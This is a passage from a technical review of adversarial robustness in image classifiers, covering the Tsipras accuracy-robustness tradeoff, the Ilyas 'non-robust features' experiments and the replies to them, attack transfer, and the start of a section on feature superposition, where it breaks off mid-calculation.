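The digit experiments measured a model's robustness after widening it, and they suggest that widening may raise vulnerability. The CLIP and ObjectNet experiments tested the reverse effect. They suggest that hardening a model may narrow its range, so the CLIP results do not show that broad models are vulnerable because they are broad.

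Either could be true without the other. If CLIP loses accuracy mainly because the data used for hardening are much narrower than its original training data, hardening on broad enough data might reduce accuracy very little. Xing and colleagues did find that adding more web data steadily improved their results. The loss would then not be evidence of why CLIP was vulnerable in the first place. If instead crowded classes cause vulnerability, a model with a thousand classes would be easier to attack than a model with ten, even if hardening it did not reduce its accuracy at all. Connecting the two findings would require adversarially training models of several breadths with the same budget while keeping the classes equally similar, which none of these experiments did.

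## When accuracy and robustness provably conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which accuracy must fall as robustness rises. Experiments can show this pattern but cannot prove that it is unavoidable. The conflict arises from demanding very high accuracy on a particular kind of data. It does not depend on a wide range of classes or tasks, since this task has only two classes.

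### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Given the label, they are independent of one another.

Let p = 0.95, d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and η = 3/√3072, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52.2% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1/√3072, which is a third of η, so it has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

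An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves each mean from ηy to −ηy. Under this attack, the average of the weak features is typically three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same budget is far too small to turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

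The attack works because many tiny shifts in the same direction add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained. In this task the weak features are also useful, and a classifier that ignores them loses 4.87 points of standard accuracy.

### The limit on every classifier

A cleverer combination of strong and weak features might seem to offer the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it cannot. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation), its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most

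δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 this limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves. Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points, and below 95% the formula imposes no real restriction.

The proof is short. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the opposite class and leaves the strong feature alone. For any classifier, let A be how often it outputs the class opposite to the one the weak features indicate when the strong feature agrees with them. Let B be how often it does so when the strong feature disagrees with them. On unaltered inputs the weak features come from the correct class, so contradicting them is an error:

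standard error = pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ.

Under attack they come from the wrong class, so contradicting them is correct. The strong feature is still right with probability p, which now means that it disagrees with the weak features with probability p:

accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB ≤ δp/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

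The factor of 19 arises because the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of unaltered inputs and 95% of attacked ones. To be very accurate on unaltered data, a classifier must follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. It must then do the same under attack, because nothing in an input shows whether it has been attacked.

More data does not help, because the proof already uses the true distribution. With unlimited data, a learner could at best learn that distribution exactly, and the most accurate classifier for it (the Bayes-optimal classifier) relies heavily on the weak features. The training objective does make a difference. For slightly more informative weak features, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard kind of linear classifier trained on unlimited data reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of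 the same classifier gives standard and robust accuracy of p.

### Whether images meet the conditions

The conflict arises only when the strong feature is sometimes wrong, the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features, and the attacked inputs look just like natural inputs from the other class.

If the strong feature were never wrong, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. For images, the natural candidates for strong features are the ones people use. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that people are both accurate and robust, since the usual perturbations are too small to see. Tsipras and colleagues had answered this kind of argument by noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.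 Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but not that it is compatible with accuracy a few points higher. In the worked example, the conflict is over those last few points.

Ilyas and colleagues' work on fragile but predictive features suggests that the budget condition is also plausible. The remaining condition concerns the resemblance between attacked inputs and natural ones.

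In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real classes are too far apart for an attacker to move an image from one to another. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget |
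|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget, which Yang and colleagues proved is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

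This classifier needs access to every possible image in each class. If it has only a training set, a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to some dog image in the set than to any cat image.

The measurements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the worked example, half from each class, the closest of the 625 million opposite-class pairs would be about 3.8 apart in L-infinity distance, or 35 times the attack budget. The distance is so large because it is the largest of 3,072 weak-feature differences, each with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Yet no classifier for that task is both robust and 99% accurate on new data. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in the task overlap, because normal distributions have infinite tails. The distributions do overlap, but a sample would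 not reveal it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and expect any close pairs to be too rare to appear in a test set. In high dimensions, though, the conflict can exist even when a sample contains no close pairs.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the resemblance more directly. They used the data manifold, a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values that contains the images a given process can produce. Nobody knows the manifold for real photographs, so they built FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. A program takes the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, so every possible image corresponds to a choice of letter, typeface and transformation.

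Stutz and colleagues attacked their networks in two ways. The ordinary attack changed pixels within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and the resulting images left the manifold almost at a right angle. The nearest genuine image was nearly always the original. The other attack changed only the controls of the program that generated the letters, so its output was always a genuine letter that the network misclassified. Stutz and colleagues argue that these on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, since the same images could appear in a test set.

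As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, but without adversarial training the success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed. So making a given network more accurate did not make it more fragile. In the comparison of 18 ImageNet models, the more accurate models tended to be more fragile, but those models differed in design.

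The proof depends on attacked inputs being indistinguishable from natural ones, so that a classifier cannot label the attacked inputs correctly without mislabelling natural ones. If attacked images lie off the manifold, where natural images never occur, a classifier could in principle label them correctly without losing standard accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues also object that the attacker in the theorem changes the true label. This is correct in the worked example. For a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong class by about 66 million to 1 and the strong feature favours the right class by 19 to 1, so the combined odds favour the wrong class by over three million to one. Such an input counts as an adversarial example only if someone outside the data, such as a person who notices only the strong feature, decides its true class. People do decide the true class of photographs,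 so the objection does not make the theorem irrelevant.

The theorem still depends on a resemblance that Stutz and colleagues did not find. Their evidence is good for FONTS and for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters whose manifold they had to approximate. But these are simple images with plain backgrounds, and changing a few background pixels is enough to leave the manifold. Their approximation was poor on photographs of faces, so for photographs in general the resemblance is doubtful but not disproved.

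### Accuracy lost for lack of data

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured standard accuracy of 92.20% after ordinary training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training with L-infinity perturbation bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 respectively. If a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, this loss must have a cause other than an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness.

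Raghunathan and colleagues showed that a shortage of data can produce such a loss even when the true rule is perfectly robust. In a simplified version of their example, the true rule multiplies three inputs by the weights 1, 0 and some third number, then adds the results. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which reveals only the third weight. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit this example will set the first two to 0.

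We now add the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) to represent the perturbed copies that adversarial training supplies. Its label requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. Predictions can therefore get worse if the second input varies more than the first. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated and their average squared values are 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

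Correct information did harm here because of the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The learner favours small weights regardless of how much each input varies. The harm disappears if all the inputs vary equally, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

If this explanation is right, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, whereas the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues implies that some of it should remain. The two groups' experiments seem to disagree. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when training images were few, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Both results would fit a loss that first grows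 and then shrinks as data are added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues that this happens in a simple model with small perturbations. Min and colleagues also proved that the loss never disappears when perturbations are large enough to change the true label.

Extra unlabelled images also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large collection of new images, and a second classifier then trains adversarially on both the old and new images. With 500,000 extra images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%, or 96.4% with the extra images, so about half the loss from adversarial training remained.

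The loss in standard accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker can make to the input. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about a tenth of the image. Accuracy under this attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. One such network tested by Yang and colleagues correctly classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10's training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. A large gap between training and test results does not settle whether accuracy and robustness are compatible, since a flexible network could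 also memorise a training set drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the two provably conflict.

Changes that improve both kinds of accuracy provide more useful evidence. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, though the robust figures may be too high because they used a ten-step attack. The network without dropout was therefore not at an unavoidable limit.

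Some of the lost accuracy may bring no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change their predicted class. Weakening the training perturbations on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its standard accuracy. Weakening them on all the other images made the network much less robust.

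### Two theorems from October 2026

More data does not always remove the loss. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model classifies a new item using labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. The models were simplified versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Kumano pretrained them adversarially on many two-class tasks built from normal distributions. The tasks share the same means and variances, but each applies its own random rotation to the data.

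If the features are uncorrelated, a feature with variance v and a mean of m times the label has a best weight of m/v on unaltered data. Against an attacker with an L2 budget, the best weight is m/(v + τ), where τ grows with the budget. A feature that is reliable only because its variance is tiny therefore loses most of its weight.

Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The second is more reliable because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the first's is two. The best weights for unaltered data are 2 and 30, which give 99.98% standard accuracy. At a budget of about 1.04, τ equals 1 and the best robust weights are 1 and 0.30. These give 98.2% standard accuracy and 84.1% robust accuracy, while weights of 2 and 30 give almost no robust accuracy.

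Kumano proved that the loss of standard accuracy persists even with unlimited pretraining tasks and unlimited examples in each. It disappears only if the budget is zero or every direction that carries information about the class has the same variance. When the variances are equal, τ scales all the relevant weights equally, so the classifier's decisions do not change. The distributions overlap, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, so applying the result to images raises the same doubt.

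Kumano also trained six-layer transformers of a more standard design on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. These experiments used finite data, so they cannot test whether the loss of standard accuracy would persist with unlimited data.

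In theory, given enough layers, pretraining tasks and examples, a single adversarially pretrained transformer approaches the lowest possible robust error on every task in the family, including tasks it was not trained on. The remaining loss of standard accuracy depends on the budget and on the means and variances, so covering more tasks does not increase it. However, the tasks in this theory are all rotations of one another, and real tasks differ far more.

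Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared decision boundaries instead of accuracies. They allowed a two-class classifier to be any division of the input space and asked how far the best adversarially trained boundary can lie from the Bayes-optimal one. They assumed that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the optimal boundary. Under this assumption, within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners.

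This improves on an earlier bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For a CIFAR-10-sized input and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, so shrinking the budget would barely change the bound. The new expression for boundaries with corners, √ε, is 0.18 at the same budget.

The limit of δp/(1 − p) in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, so greater flexibility cannot remove it. Morris and colleagues incorrectly describe the theorem as one about linear classifiers, and contrast their own result with conflicts that arise when classifiers are too simple.

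The two results are compatible, because a small shift in the boundary can greatly reduce accuracy if many inputs lie near it. In the worked example, a typical input is only about 0.054 from the averaging classifier's boundary, so moving the boundary by that much could change a large share of the predictions. For smooth boundaries, the theorem's constant also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions if the other properties of the data stay fixed. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, their product is about 96, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem guarantees nothing useful for images at the usual budgets. It does guarantee that, for data meeting its assumptions, the adversarially trained boundary approaches the optimal one as the budget shrinks to zero.

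## Useful but fragile features in real datasets

Tsipras and colleagues designed their task to contain thousands of weak, easily reversed features. Most of the same researchers then looked for such features in real photographs, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) they concluded that ordinary image datasets contain many of them, although people cannot see them. If so, many adversarial examples work by altering features that improve a classifier's accuracy.

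### Usefulness with and without an attacker

The definitions are for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if this still holds, with γ in place of ρ, after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may apply to each input:

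E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature is useful on unaltered data but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

The worked example for the task of Tsipras and colleagues has two useful features, one robust and one fragile. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of about 0.95. The attack with a budget of 0.108 lowers the strong feature's usefulness to 0.79 and the average's to −0.95.

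Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to prefer the strong feature. Suppose the classifier multiplies each feature f by a weight w_f, adds a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ].

Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, so at equal weight the fragile average lowers the loss more than the strong feature does. Practical losses are more complicated, but they are also averages over unaltered data. Adversarial training instead penalises reliance on anything the attacker can reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that non-robust features interfere more with other features. Since nothing in the data marks fragile features as illegitimate, Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will need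 human priors built into their training.

The definition is broader than it appears. The online journal Distill published a set of replies to the paper in August 2019, and in one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. For example, one can add to a robust feature a thousand times some quantity that is zero in every natural image. The sum equals the original feature on all the data, so it is just as useful, but a tiny perturbation can change it greatly in either direction. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) described similar mixtures of a useful robust part and a useless fragile part. Responding to the replies in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that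 the experiments rule them out as an explanation. The paper's claim therefore depends more on its experiments than on its formulas.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust classifier. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), from which the final layer computes the class scores. They built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

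1. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
2. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the adjusted image.
3. Add x_r to the new training set with the label y.

The starting image is chosen independently of the label y, so whatever remains of it should not help to predict y. The rebuilt image therefore predicts y mainly through the information that the robust network extracted from x. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images in the same way using an ordinarily trained network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attack budgets measured in the L2 norm.

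| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the images from the robust network produced a fairly robust classifier, and the control shows that rebuilding images does not have this effect by itself. The results were the same when the new classifier's architecture differed from that of the network that supplied the features. Architecture and training method therefore cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because the same architecture and method gave very different robustness on different data.

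Training on the rebuilt images still makes a classifier much less robust than adversarial training does. At a budget of 0.25, the classifier's robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.5% on rebuilt versions of the test images, and 48.3% on the original test images. About half of this drop comes from testing on new images, and the rest from testing on original images instead of rebuilt ones.

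Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a much larger gap when they repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. At 8/255, a network trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. To find out why, they rebuilt the images again, this time from the features of the network trained on the rebuilt images. The results looked like the random starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The network apparently still used non-robust features, so the filter had not removed them all.

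### Relabelling adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image x of class y, choose a target class t.
3. Perturb x with 100 steps of projected gradient descent that lower the classifier's loss for class t. The L2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet.
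4. Label the perturbed image t.
5. Train a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

To a person, almost every image in the random-target training set is mislabelled, and every image in the fixed-target set is. The random version draws each target from all the classes with equal probability. The fixed version always uses the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every deer becomes a "dog". Both versions nevertheless taught the new classifier to recognise real images:

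| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it groups together are dogs. On the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues collected, accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets, so quirks of the original test set cannot explain the result.

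The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by only 0.1. If the labels are random (+1 for "cat", −1 for "dog"), the feature has no average correlation with them before the attack. The attack pushes the feature towards the assigned label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A learner could use this weak correlation to classify every real cat and dog correctly without any non-robust feature. With fixed targets, every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so the correlation is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and a learner that relied on the feature would get every real image wrong.

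Robust features do leak in this way. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) took ten provably robust linear features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. It scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target data and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target data. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. His estimate is a lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from the leaked signal. He found no leakage with fixed targets, and he considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to deal with leakage.

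Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the classifier trained on the fixed-target data had learned more from the invisible perturbations or from the visible objects. A classifier that relied on the objects would assign test images to the next class in the list. The new classifier did so for 16.2% of the test images but gave the correct class for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the perturbations. When they made the perturbations by attacking a robust network instead, the classifier gave the correct class for only 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%.

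The fixed-target result also answers the objection about mixtures. If only the robust part of a feature were useful, the perturbation would reverse just the useless part. The new classifier would then associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on real images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features at all. He trained a target network f and ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss L(f, x, t) for the target class t. His attack lowers

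L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y),

so that it fools f while the other ten networks keep giving the correct class y. With an L2 budget, this attack succeeded against f 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of its examples made a newly trained network choose the target class. For the standard attack, the figures were 99.9% and 82.5%.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks. The table shows how often the new classifier gave the correct class and how often it gave the next class in the list.

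| Attack used to make the training images | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Training on Nakkiran's examples taught the classifier almost nothing about the correct classes; it learned the visible objects under their shifted names. His results are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues, because his L2 budget was 2.5, five times theirs. But his results for the standard L-infinity attack suggest a limit to their finding. The classifier trained on those examples relied on the visible objects more often than on the perturbations, so networks do not always rely on fragile features when these conflict with the visible objects.

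Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in any reasonable sense. Every image is black or white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. Yet when he trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to become very sensitive to small differences. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

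Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such flaws exist. They said they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features, only to show that repairing flaws in models would not remove the problem. This claim is narrower than the paper's statement that vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well. It is also much easier to defend, because the fixed-target experiment can succeed even if only some adversarial examples contain useful features.

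Crawford and colleagues confirmed the main results on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones, against 11.3% and 7.8% for perturbations made with Nakkiran's method. They then estimated how often a standard attack exploits a quirk of one network rather than a real feature of the data. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation changed the average output of four retrained copies of the network, relative to the typical difference between images of the two classes. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Quirks seem to matter mostly at small budgets, though the method assumes that any perturbation that affects the copies alters real features of the data.

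Random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes restored the original class for 85.7% of the non-transferring examples but only 4.5% of the standard ones.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations matter at all. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then relabelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 that were wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's outputs. The wrong labels carry information about what the old model had learned.

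Engstrom and colleagues replied that the old model must be passing features to the new one, since their experiment also works when the two models have different designs. For example, a half-trained model might label a horse on grass a "frog" because most frog pictures are green, and a new model could learn from this mistake to associate green with frogs. They also pointed to Nakkiran's examples, which the old model assigns to their target classes just as it does standard adversarial examples. Yet a new model trained on them learns nothing useful.

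Wallace's labels carry information because they depend on how each image looks to the old network, whereas the labels in the fixed-target experiment depend only on the true class, so a new classifier can learn the correct classes only from the perturbations. Still, Wallace showed that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features.

### Why attacks transfer between models

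Shared features would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn the same useful patterns, including the fragile ones. A perturbation that reverses the fragile patterns for one network then also reverses them for the other.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on fixed-target images made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that learned more from the fixed-target images were easier to fool. Five designs is a small sample, and some other property of a design could affect both results.

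Nakkiran's experiment is better evidence because he changed the perturbations directly. When he stopped them from transferring to other networks, new classifiers also no longer learned the correct classes from them. Both effects would follow if the perturbations no longer contained features that other networks use.

The sharing has limits, however. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from images without labels: matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. Attacks transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

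They also trained with all four methods on images rebuilt from ordinary and robust networks, then fitted a linear classifier to what each method had learned. For CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from an ordinary network, the worst of the four methods reached 31% of the accuracy it had reached with natural images. For images rebuilt from a robust network, the worst method reached 79%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and not really useful.

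This is consistent with the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. A pattern could be good evidence that a picture shows a dog and still be no help in filling in a missing patch. But the result shows that the data alone do not determine which fragile features a model uses. Engstrom and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that only certain architectures might be able to learn some of these features.

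### When fragile features help and when they mislead

Useful, non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 59.2% on a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used only random targets, so leaked robust features may account for part of these scores.

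Adversarial training reduced balanced accuracy on the unaltered tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. One possible explanation is that the fragile features help under the original conditions but fail when conditions change. The benefit may not extend to other datasets, since Moayeri and colleagues saw no comparable gain from adversarial training on corrupted ImageNet images.

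A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that fragile patterns misled the ordinary network on that 4.3%. When they filtered out the finest detail, it classified up to 31.8% of those images correctly. However, any two networks disagree on some images, and when images are chosen because a network got them wrong, almost any change to them will correct a few of the errors. The 4.3% therefore probably overestimates how often fragile features mislead.

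A classifier can rely on fragile features even when accuracy and robustness are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-dimensional task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Adversarial training produces the robust one by making the classifier ignore a predictive feature it does not need. This supports the weak form of the claim about breadth, in which the training method is at fault, more than the strong form.

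This explanation does not directly involve breadth. Breadth could matter indirectly, because a model that must separate more classes probably needs more features, and ordinary training adds fragile features as readily as robust ones. But the ordinary classifier that Mouton and colleagues trained on the pneumonia task had almost no resistance to attack, even though the task has only two classes.

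## Representing more concepts than there are dimensions

A model that separates more classes probably needs more features, but each layer of a network represents its input with a fixed number of values, called its dimensions. If a layer has more features than dimensions, the directions that represent them must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and several groups have argued that it makes networks vulnerable to attack.

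### Overlap and interference

Suppose a layer represents feature i by a direction v_i of length 1, and the feature has the value a_i on a particular input. The layer's output h is the sum of a_i v_i over all the features. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference, the effect of the other features on the reading of feature j. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space with m dimensions can contain at most m such directions.

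The overlaps can be small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a classical lower bound. Among d directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) ).

ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, which makes this bound about 0.031.

Such small overlaps do little harm on ordinary data because most features are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs. A photograph of a dog contains few of the other things a network can recognise, so only a few terms in the sum are nonzero. The network can also filter out the remaining interference by subtracting a small constant from each reading and passing the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

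An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data never contain. Suppose every overlap were 0.031, and an attacker could change each of the 999 other features by 0.05 in whichever direction raised the reading of feature j. The total shift would be

999 × 0.031 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5,

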